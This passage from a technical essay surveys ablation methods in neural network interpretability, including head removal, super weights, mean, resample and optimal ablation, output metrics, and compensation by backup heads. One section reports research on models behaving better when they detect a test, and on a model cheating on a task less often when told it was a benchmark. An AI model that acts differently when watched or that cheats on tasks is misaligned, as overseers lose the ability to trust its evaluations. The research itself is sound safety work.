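| 1.5B | Trivia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Earlier map only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | Trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues take the losses in the smaller model as evidence that the reasoning heads help it reason, but this evidence is weak. Each year's two AIME exams have only 30 problems in total, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem, and the larger model's rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four. Because the models' outputs are partly random, another run might give different counts. In the smaller model, removing the earlier map's heads also did more harm on GPQA and AMC than removing the reasoning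 heads.

Removing the trivia heads did by far the most damage in the smaller model, including on mathematics. Those heads probably do something that every answer depends on, such as keeping the text coherent. The same caution applies to an experiment in which Park and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions and then removed about ten of the heads that had emerged. Scores on every benchmark fell sharply, often close to zero. This shows that the model needed those heads, but not that their function was reasoning.

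Turning heads down instead of off had more mixed effects. The researchers took heads that had emerged early in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for correct answers, and halved the outputs of the same heads in the original model. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 3.3, or from four problems to one, but its score rose from 38.5 to 42.1 on AMC and from 56 to 63 on MATH, another set of competition problems. If these differences are real, a head can help with one kind of mathematics and hinder another.

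### Removing a head and restoring it

Two tests of the same head can point to different layers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The version they used has 18 layers, each with three heads that compare the features in a row, so removing each of these heads in turn takes 54 removals. They gave it rows of three random numbers a, b and c, with the target a × b + c.

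Removing head 2 from layer 0 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of removing any other head. A second test, *activation patching*, runs the model on an altered input but replaces one head's output with its output on the original input. The closer this moves the prediction to its original value, the more that head contributes to the difference between the two predictions. By this measure, head 2 had its largest effect at layer 6.

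Removing a head and patching it can give different results because the head's output may hardly vary between inputs. Suppose a head outputs 5.1 on the original input and 5.0 on the altered one. Removing it takes away 5.1, but patching restores only 0.1. Such a head would be necessary for the prediction but would explain little of the difference between the two predictions.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how narrowly each head focuses its attention. In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 were almost equally focused, but removing head 0 had almost no effect. A head with a sharp attention pattern can look important in a picture of the network even when the prediction doesn't depend on it.

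On a second task, with 50 features and a target equal to the square of their sum, removing head 2 had the largest effect at layer 16. The researchers tentatively attribute the move from layer 0 to layer 16 to the harder task. But removing the head at layer 0 still had an effect of 0.066 on that task, compared with 0.074 at layer 16, so the early head seems to have stayed important while a late one also became important.

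Their result for whole layers is less informative. When they replaced the entire residual stream after any layer with the stream from the original input, the prediction recovered almost completely. They consider this consistent with information being spread widely through the network, but restoring the whole stream would restore the prediction in any network, because the later layers calculate the prediction from that stream.

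### Random damage to attention weights

A researcher can disable random parts of one type of component instead of testing every head. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* did this to three models that find objects in photographs, draw a box around each and name it. The researchers zeroed up to half of the attention weights in one type of component, in slices of 32, and repeated each test with 100 random choices of slices.

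DETR, the original model of this family, has an encoder that processes the picture and a decoder that produces the boxes. When its designers trained it without the encoder, detection accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Using predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. The researchers therefore expected the encoder to be the least sensitive part of the trained model.

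The encoder's attention was the most sensitive. Zeroing half of its weights lowered the score for box placement by 39 points and for object naming by 29. The same damage to the attention that carries picture information into the decoder lowered box placement by 26 points, while naming held up until the damage reached 50%. Damaging the decoder's attention among its own boxes hardly affected placement and slightly improved naming. The designers' figures and the later ones use different measures, so 3.9 and 39 are not directly comparable, but the ranking changed completely. As with the fraud detector, a model trained without a part can learn to compensate for its absence.

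Averaging over 100 random choices reliably estimates how fragile a type of component is. But the average can hide a few slices that matter a great deal, as overall accuracy can in the classifiers.

### One weight that ruins a model

In a few language models, a single weight matters more than most whole layers. Yu and colleagues discovered these *super weights*. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiments of removing them in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on four-choice science questions, where guessing gives 25%.

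| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B looks much less damaged on the questions than on ordinary text. The researchers counted whichever of the four listed answers the model assigned the highest probability as its choice, and a model that can no longer write sensible text may still rank four answers fairly well.

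Super weights lie in the matrices through which blocks of neurons write to the residual stream, and each produces an enormous spike in the activity there. Yu and colleagues located them by looking for these spikes in a single run, so they didn't have to test all seven billion weights in Mistral-7B to find its one super weight. Subramanian and colleagues checked OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages and found that the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in every passage.

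They also tried a simpler method on five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. They set the two largest weights in the relevant matrices to zero, with almost no effect. They conclude that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs", but this test can't support that. Super weights stand out by the spikes they produce, and a large weight with a small input produces none. Zeroing Qwen's largest weights had no noticeable effect, even though they were larger than OLMo-1B's, at 1.20 compared with 0.83. To find out whether those five models have super weights, someone would have to look for the spikes.

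Changing one weight can ruin Mistral-7B, so that weight is necessary, but it can't contain the answers to the science questions. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier research by Sun and colleagues, who found that the large spikes in language models stay constant whatever the input, and a signal that is the same for every question can't carry the answer to any of them.

A model can depend on a value even if that value is constant. Language models typically rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block of heads or neurons. Suppose the stream is 100, 3 and 4, where 100 is the spike, and the model rescales it to a length of 1. The second and third numbers become about 0.03 and 0.04. Without the spike they become 0.6 and 0.8, about 20 times as large, and every later layer receives numbers far outside the range it received in training. This may not be the main way that losing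 a super weight damages a model, but it shows how a model can need a part for every answer even if that part holds none of the answer's content.

Disabling the weight also removed all of Mistral-7B's above-chance accuracy on Winogrande, a test of working out what a word such as "it" refers to, as it did on the science questions. If we measure the damage as the share of above-chance accuracy lost, the weight's specificity to science is about 0.5 with Winogrande as the only control, so the weight is no more specific to science than to working out what pronouns refer to. Each further control on which accuracy fell to chance would lower the figure.

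A weight's importance is also a poor guide to whether training it will help a model learn something new. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of OLMo-1B's supposed super weights on science questions and froze everything else. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, although they ran this comparison only once. They had ranked the supposed super weights by size, and the removal test had confirmed only two in this model, so many of the others may have been large but unimportant.

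### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Developers now apply the same idea to patterns of activity relevant to safety. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Anthropic looked in Claude Opus 4.6 for the internal representation of being tested, inhibited it and reran its automated tests of the model's behaviour.

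In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result from the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each model. Inhibiting the representation led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperating with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up and helping with misuse. Results on other tests changed little.

A strong enough push in any direction can make a model worse at its job, including spotting harmful requests. A modest increase therefore has to be compared with the standard control, which repeats the experiment with random directions of the same size. If help with misuse rose from 4% to 7% of conversations, but random directions raised it to 6.5%, little of the rise would have to do with tests.

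Even an increase well above that control would have two possible explanations, and Anthropic considers both. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case it would be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than the results suggest. Or thinking "this might be a test" may be part of how it recognises misuse, including with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to inhibit the representation on a sample of harmful requests from real users. If the model became more compliant on those too, that would support the second explanation.

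The inhibition may also have been incomplete. Mowshowitz notes that it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but may have had little effect on awareness that the model didn't mention. In that case, complete inhibition could have a larger effect than the one Anthropic measured.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that Anthropic used the method again in its work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its test transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card has little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because a transcript can show a thought about testing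 next to a choice, but researchers have to remove the thought to learn whether the choice would have been different.

An experiment with prompts suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line may also have served as a hint to behave well, and inhibiting the internal representation would not give the model that hint.

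## What stands in for the removed part, and how the output change is measured

A researcher who removes a component has to choose what replaces its output, because later layers still take an input. Deleting a head outright is the same as choosing zeros, because the head's output is added to the residual stream.

Let A(x) be a component's output on input x, M(x) the model's normal output, and M(x, a) the model's output when a replaces A(x).

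| Method | Substitute a | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything the component outputs |
| Mean ablation | Average of A(x′) over a reference set of inputs | How the output varies between inputs |
| Resample ablation | A(x′) for another input x′, drawn at random | The variation that belongs to x, with another input's in its place |
| Noise | A(x) + ε, where ε is random | Some of the detail, depending on the size of ε |
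| Optimal ablation | The constant that minimises the average distance between M(x, a) and M(x) | How the output varies between inputs |

Park and colleagues explain the first two methods by splitting a head's output into its average, μ, and its deviation from that average on each input, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation *total* if the substitute carries no information about the input. Adding noise to a part's output A(x) is only a partial ablation, because the sum still contains A(x). Replacing a layer's output with a linear estimate computed from the layer's input is also partial.

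Suppose a component outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three inputs, and the next layer subtracts 10. The last three columns show the next layer's result after each kind of ablation. In this round of resampling, the first input gets the second's value, the second gets the third's, and the third gets the first's.

| Component's output | Next layer's normal result | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
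| 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | −10 | 0 | −1 |

After zero or mean ablation, the next layer receives the same value for all three inputs. The average squared difference from the normal results is 0.67 under mean ablation and 100.67 under zero ablation. The extra 100 is the square of the constant 10, which zero ablation also removes. Under resampling, if each input is equally likely to get any of the three values, the average squared difference is 1.33, twice that for mean ablation, because the substitute varies as much as the original but independently of it.

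### The missing constant

Zero ablation is simple, but the main objection to it is that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this objection, though it uses zero ablation in its experiments.

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, give the example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Its output carries no information about the input, but zeroing it could make the model much worse. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. They applied it to a small transformer they had trained to continue number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. Ablating the heads in the middle layer raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001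 to 0.0002. They concluded that these heads' outputs hardly depend on the input and that the heads are therefore less useful than others.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can depend on a constant, such as the spike that a super weight produces. Mean ablation would leave the spike in place and cause almost no damage.

A good argument for zero ablation is that it tests whether the model can do without a component altogether. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that zeroing a component's output is equivalent to deleting the component, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a constant. Kadem and Zheng accordingly call zero ablation a clear test of necessity.

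García-Carrasco and colleagues got very different results from zero ablation and mean ablation. They worked backward through GPT-2 Small and permanently removed every component that hardly affected its prediction of the last letter of acronyms, such as the O in CEO. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by up to 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they shrank it by 33% and replaced all but two of its 144 attention heads with constants, and it still got every test example right.

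Park and colleagues zeroed the heads in their study of reasoning models because mean ablation barely distinguished the reasoning heads from the comparison heads. In early trials, mean ablation of either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. This is weak support for zero ablation, since the two groups may matter about equally. Park and colleagues do limit their claim, and treat a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is complete removal.

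### States the network never meets

Removing a component can do damage because later layers lack the information it supplied, or because the substitute puts them in a state that never arises in normal use. Li and Janson call the first effect *deletion* and count the second as *spoofing*, meaning that the substitute inserts misleading information. The mix of the two effects is unknown and can differ between components, so their ablation results can be hard to compare.

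Spoofing can also happen when the new state is normal but comes from a different input. For example, a classifier might rely on a single component to choose between two answers. With no information from that component, it should give each answer a probability of 0.5. If it instead gets the component's output from an input whose correct answer is the other one, it will be certain of the wrong answer. The error is much worse, although no more information about the original input is missing.

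Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs of abnormal states in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification, is now a standard test case. Some late attention heads copy the name they attend to, and these heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name.

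The researchers disrupted the second "John" in two ways. When they changed it to "Mary", so that "John" became the correct answer, the heads' attention switched to "John" in the same pattern. When they added random noise to the numbers that represent the word, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the normal outputs of some earlier heads that guide this attention fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after the name change, but only about half of it after the noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as hiding the name.

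The choice of replacement also affected where the model seemed to store knowledge. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, adding noise produced a peak in the measured effect at the neuron blocks around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as when the researchers swapped in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, because the model could still plausibly encounter the altered sentence.

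### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing is a method of testing an explanation of a network by resampling everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. Its developers prefer resampling to zero and mean ablation. They reason that if a component doesn't matter for a behaviour, its output on any other input should work just as well.

They object that a mean can be as unnatural as a zero. A component that outputs 0 and 20 equally often has a mean of 10, which it never produces. Such a value can affect performance arbitrarily. Suppose replacing a component's output with its mean raises a model's price estimates by $5. This increases the errors on houses the model usually overprices, making the component look useful, and reduces them on houses it underprices, making the component look harmful, though it may be irrelevant in both cases.

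Replacing a component's output with a fixed value can also hide the network's dependence on how that output varies. If a backup takes over whenever the component outputs zero, zeroing the component does little harm, but replacing its output with a wrong nonzero value may do a lot of harm.

Resampling is therefore a strict test of whether a component is irrelevant, but a worse measure of how much it matters, because the measured harm includes the effect of false information as well as the effect of lost information, as in the classifier with two answers.

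Resampling doesn't guarantee a natural state either, because two values can each be normal but never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose we plot the outputs of two neurons as a point that always lies within 1 of the centre. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. If we take the first neuron's output from one and the second neuron's from the other, we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Enough of these exchanges will produce impossible points for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

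Whether an unnatural state spoils the experiment depends on how later layers respond to it. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers give the same result with or without it, and pernicious if, for example, it triggers a computation that the model doesn't use on normal inputs. Li and Janson argue that almost every change to a component creates a combination of values that never occurs on normal inputs, because the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value.

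Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for a way to detect the pernicious cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network out of its normal range. They then overwrote activity in about 1.4 million trials to change the models' answers, and switched off the planted pathways to see which successes had depended on them.

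The distance between the altered state and natural states was a poor guide to whether an intervention had worked through a planted pathway. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures had an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, because the interventions that had worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the others. A better test held later neurons to their normal ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUC was at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was often unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

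Planting a pathway shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on verb agreement, in which the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from their search. All these interventions were meant to produce a particular answer, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary removals.

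### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They ask how well the model could do on a task without the component, and choose the substitute

a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

E is the average over the task's inputs, and L is the distance between two outputs, which they measure with KL divergence. The component's importance is the average distance that remains when a* is in place.

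They consider this the canonical choice because no other total ablation can do less damage. A substitute drawn at random, without regard to the input, is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is the average of the damage those constants do. None of them does less damage than a*. If resampling does more damage than a*, the extra can't come from lost information about the input, because a* carries none either.

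In the example with outputs of 9, 10 and 11, a* equals the mean, 10, if we measure damage by the squared difference. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant under this measure whenever the rest of the network is linear. If we add one more layer that squares its input, the normal results become 1, 0 and 1.

| Substitute | Final result | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 9,867 |
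| Mean (10) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Resample | 0 or 1 | 0.44 |
| Optimal (about 10.8) | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The mean is now worse than resampling, and the optimal constant, a*, is a value the component never outputs. No formula gives a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks.

They compared the methods on the indirect object identification task, using the 144 heads and 12 neuron blocks of GPT-2 Small. They also tested a paired substitute, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They think this is perhaps the best of the older methods for tasks where suitable pairs exist.

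| Substitute | Average damage (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with paired | Optimal damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.59 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.83 | 33% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.83 | 18% |
| Paired | 0.0296 | – | 89% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.91 | – |

Optimal ablation produced the ranking of components closest to the paired method's. For the median component, it did a ninth as much damage as zero ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing caused most of the damage in the older measurements.

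That conclusion depends on counting the loss of a needed constant as spoofing. In the first example, 100 of the squared difference of 100.67 would count as spoofing, although the next layer depends on receiving about 10. Optimal ablation shows how much the model needs the information the component provides about each input, but it can't show whether the model needs the component at all.

Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. When the researchers kept 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections and replaced the rest with optimal constants, the output was 32% closer to the full model's than with paired substitutes, 62% closer than with means and 88% closer than with resampling. They searched for the best circuit separately under each method.

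Some of that improvement could come from the constants themselves. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The risk seems greater for circuits than for single components, because researchers fit constants for many components at once. Li and Janson also accept that some spoofing remains. If a component always carries a strong, exact signal, there may be no constant that later layers would treat as "unknown".

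### When the choice changes the conclusion

Several later studies compared methods and found that they roughly agree on the effect of removing a few parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first neuron block of GPT-2 Small was the most important part for recalling facts under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps, though the size of the effect differed.

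*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) ran the same check on damaged weights. Replacing the weights with their matrix's average instead of zero typically changed the KL divergence by about 2%. Using each column's average changed it by about 55% but ranked the lesions similarly by severity.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because a mean is often very close to zero, and replacing activity with the mean is then almost the same as replacing it with zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy that the two methods caused. In five models with average activity near zero, including Llama and Mistral, the correlation was 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, it was only 0.541. Much of the research on replacement methods uses GPT-2, so disputes about these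 methods may be sharper for GPT-2 than for other models.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the outputs of a random half of the neurons inside attention heads. One of the replacements they tried was each neuron's most common value. They measured how accurately Mistral 7B predicted the next token, RoBERTa filled in missing tokens, and ViT classified photographs.

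| Substitute | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

The three constants did about equally well, and resampling did much worse. But the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-written text or, for ViT, random pixels. That is a harsher test than drawing them from ordinary inputs, as causal scrubbing does.

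The choice of replacement matters most when researchers keep a small circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another when the researchers removed the components they had identified as necessary. When they kept only those components, the model kept its correct prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resample ablation. Zero ablation did better partly because it also silenced components that normally lower the answer's logit. That logit could even end up higher than in the intact model, so a high logit is weak evidence that the circuit is sufficient.

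*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested a well-known circuit of 26 heads for indirect object identification. The circuit's discoverers had replaced everything outside it with averages and found that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Resampling instead of averaging gave lower scores, while replacing individual connections instead of whole components gave higher ones. The median score was well above 100% when individual connections were replaced in the version that best matched the discoverers' description of the circuit.

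Miller and colleagues traced part of the problem to a disagreement about the task. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program instead of trained, that calculates what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that use resampling against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three fell short. All three perfectly matched the circuit that resampling requires.

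The same reasoning applies to the sentences about John and Mary. Averages over such sentences still contain whatever leads the model to predict a name next. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the prediction that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice between names.

### Logits, probabilities and correct answers

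The apparent size of an effect also depends on the output measure. Suppose the only possible next words are "Mary", the correct answer, with a logit of 4, and "John", with a logit of 0. Removing a head lowers the logit for "Mary" to 2. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each correct token. For a single token, perplexity is 1/p.

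| Measure | Intact | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.07 |
| Perplexity | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the logits has halved, but the top answer is the same, so accuracy, like the fraud detector's verdict, is unchanged.

Now suppose that further removals each lower the logit of "Mary" by 2, taking its probability from 0.98 to 0.88, then 0.50, then 0.12. Judged by probability, the first removal looks much less important than the next two, although all three lowered the logit equally. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probability exaggerates effects near a tipping point like this one and hides them elsewhere. It recommends using several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly proportional to changes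 in the logits.

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that measuring the change in probability can miss whole components. Two heads in GPT-2 Small push against the correct name. The researchers used activation patching to restore one head at a time in a run on a sentence with an altered name. Restoring a head that works against the correct name should lower that name's probability, but the probability was only 0.03 in the altered run, so it could fall by at most 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and just missed the cutoff. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was about 0.0005 before they restored anything, and neither head stood out. The logit difference identified both heads each time because it can fall below zero.

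For this reason, Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference. It is also unaffected by heads that raise every name equally, which they count as an advantage when the task is to choose between two names. This can be a drawback when the goal is to explain why the model gave its answer. Suppose the logits are 4 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 3 for "the", and removing a head lowers both names by 3. The difference between the names is still 4, but the model's top prediction changes from "Mary" to "the".

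KL divergence would reflect that change, because it compares the probabilities of all the tokens. García-Carrasco and colleagues prefer it partly because it works for any task that involves predicting one token and doesn't require specifying a wrong answer. But KL divergence is never negative, so a removal that makes the model better and one that makes it worse can have the same divergence from the intact model.

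Researchers therefore have to decide whether to compare the changed model with the intact one or with the correct answers. Li and Janson argue for comparing it with the intact model when the aim is to explain that model. A subset of components chosen for its correct answers could outperform the whole model by leaving out parts that hurt it on the task. It would then explain the original poorly, because it would not reproduce some of the original's mistakes. The intact model also provides more information to compare against, since it gives a probability for every possible next token, while a real text shows only the one that came next.

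Perplexity does use the real text, but a few very bad predictions can dominate it. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, its perplexity is 2. If an ablation changes them to 0.9 and 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 33, even though one prediction improved.

### What an average hides

Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half. The average effect of removing it is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Averaging the absolute values of the effects, as Michel and colleagues did, gives 3. KL divergence also avoids the cancellation, because it is positive whichever way the output changes.

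Average scores for whole circuits can also conceal large differences between prompts. A circuit that scores 50% on one prompt and 150% on another averages 100%, even though it doesn't match the model on either. Miller and colleagues found that the scores of the indirect-object circuit varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Scores were consistently higher when the sentence introduced the correct name second, as in "John and Mary" when the answer is Mary, than when it introduced it first.

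Even the order of the arithmetic matters. For example, the full model's logit differences on two prompts might be 1 and 4, while the circuit alone gives 2 on both.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 125% |

Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the full model's average of 2.5 gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. The circuit's discoverers used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. The second is easier to distort, because when the full model barely prefers either name on a prompt, the denominator is tiny and the percentage can be enormous. Miller and colleagues urge researchers to report a circuit's worst-case score as well as its average.

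## How the remaining parts compensate for a removal

Removing a part can change the output by much less than the part contributes, because later parts of the network change their own outputs when it is missing. Suppose a language model gives the right answer a logit 4.0 higher than the wrong answer's. The table splits this gap into contributions.

| Source | Intact model | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
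| Head A | +3.0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Gap | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Head A adds 3.0 to the gap, but removing it lowers the gap by only 1.0, because head B's contribution rises by 2.0. A researcher who measured only the change in the gap would credit head A with a third of its contribution.

### Direct and total effects

The *direct effect* of removing a part is the change in the output when every other part keeps its normal output. The *total effect* is the change when later parts are free to respond. For head A, the direct effect is −3.0 and the total effect is −1.0. Compensation is the difference:

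compensation = total effect − direct effect = −1.0 − (−3.0) = 2.0

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Researchers can estimate the direct effect without removing anything, because the residual stream is a sum. They multiply what the head adds to the stream by the weights that turn the stream into the answer's logit, while holding the model's final rescaling of the stream at its normal value.

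The direct effect can also understate a head's importance. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing to the logits itself but supply information that later heads need. Its direct effect is then near zero, but its total effect is large. The total effect should therefore be at least as large as the direct effect. When it is smaller, the remaining parts have made up for some of the loss.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

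Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across compensation while explaining how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. In the earlier example of this task, John gives a book to somebody and the model should predict "Mary". One can solve the task by listing the names so far (John, Mary, John), crossing out any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

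The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before, and others use that information to steer attention away from "John". Three *name movers* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The two heads that lower the score of the right name are *negative name movers*, and the researchers speculate that making the model less confident in this way limits its loss when it is wrong.

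To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers disabled all three known ones at once with mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now favouring "Mary", and they called the eight with the largest direct effects *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John". The label therefore describes what these heads do after the removal.

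Backups also complicate the usual test of a circuit, which checks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them, either would pass, though an explanation should include both. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a further test, *completeness*. They remove the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and compare the average logit difference F that remains:

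incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Incompleteness should be small for every set K of removed heads. It was small when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time, but a search for the worst case found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. So even a circuit that includes eight backup heads leaves out heads that matter after some removals.

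### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a language model trained without dropout, a seven-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their result shows that compensation can arise without dropout. They say it disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have contributed to compensation in GPT-2 Small.

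Researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of all the attention heads in one layer with their output on other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after. In one example, when they removed the heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 pushed much harder toward the model's original answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

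For middle layers, changes in later parts of the network made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most consistent at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes. This percentage measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the loss the network restored, so a network that always restored exactly half of the loss would score 100%.

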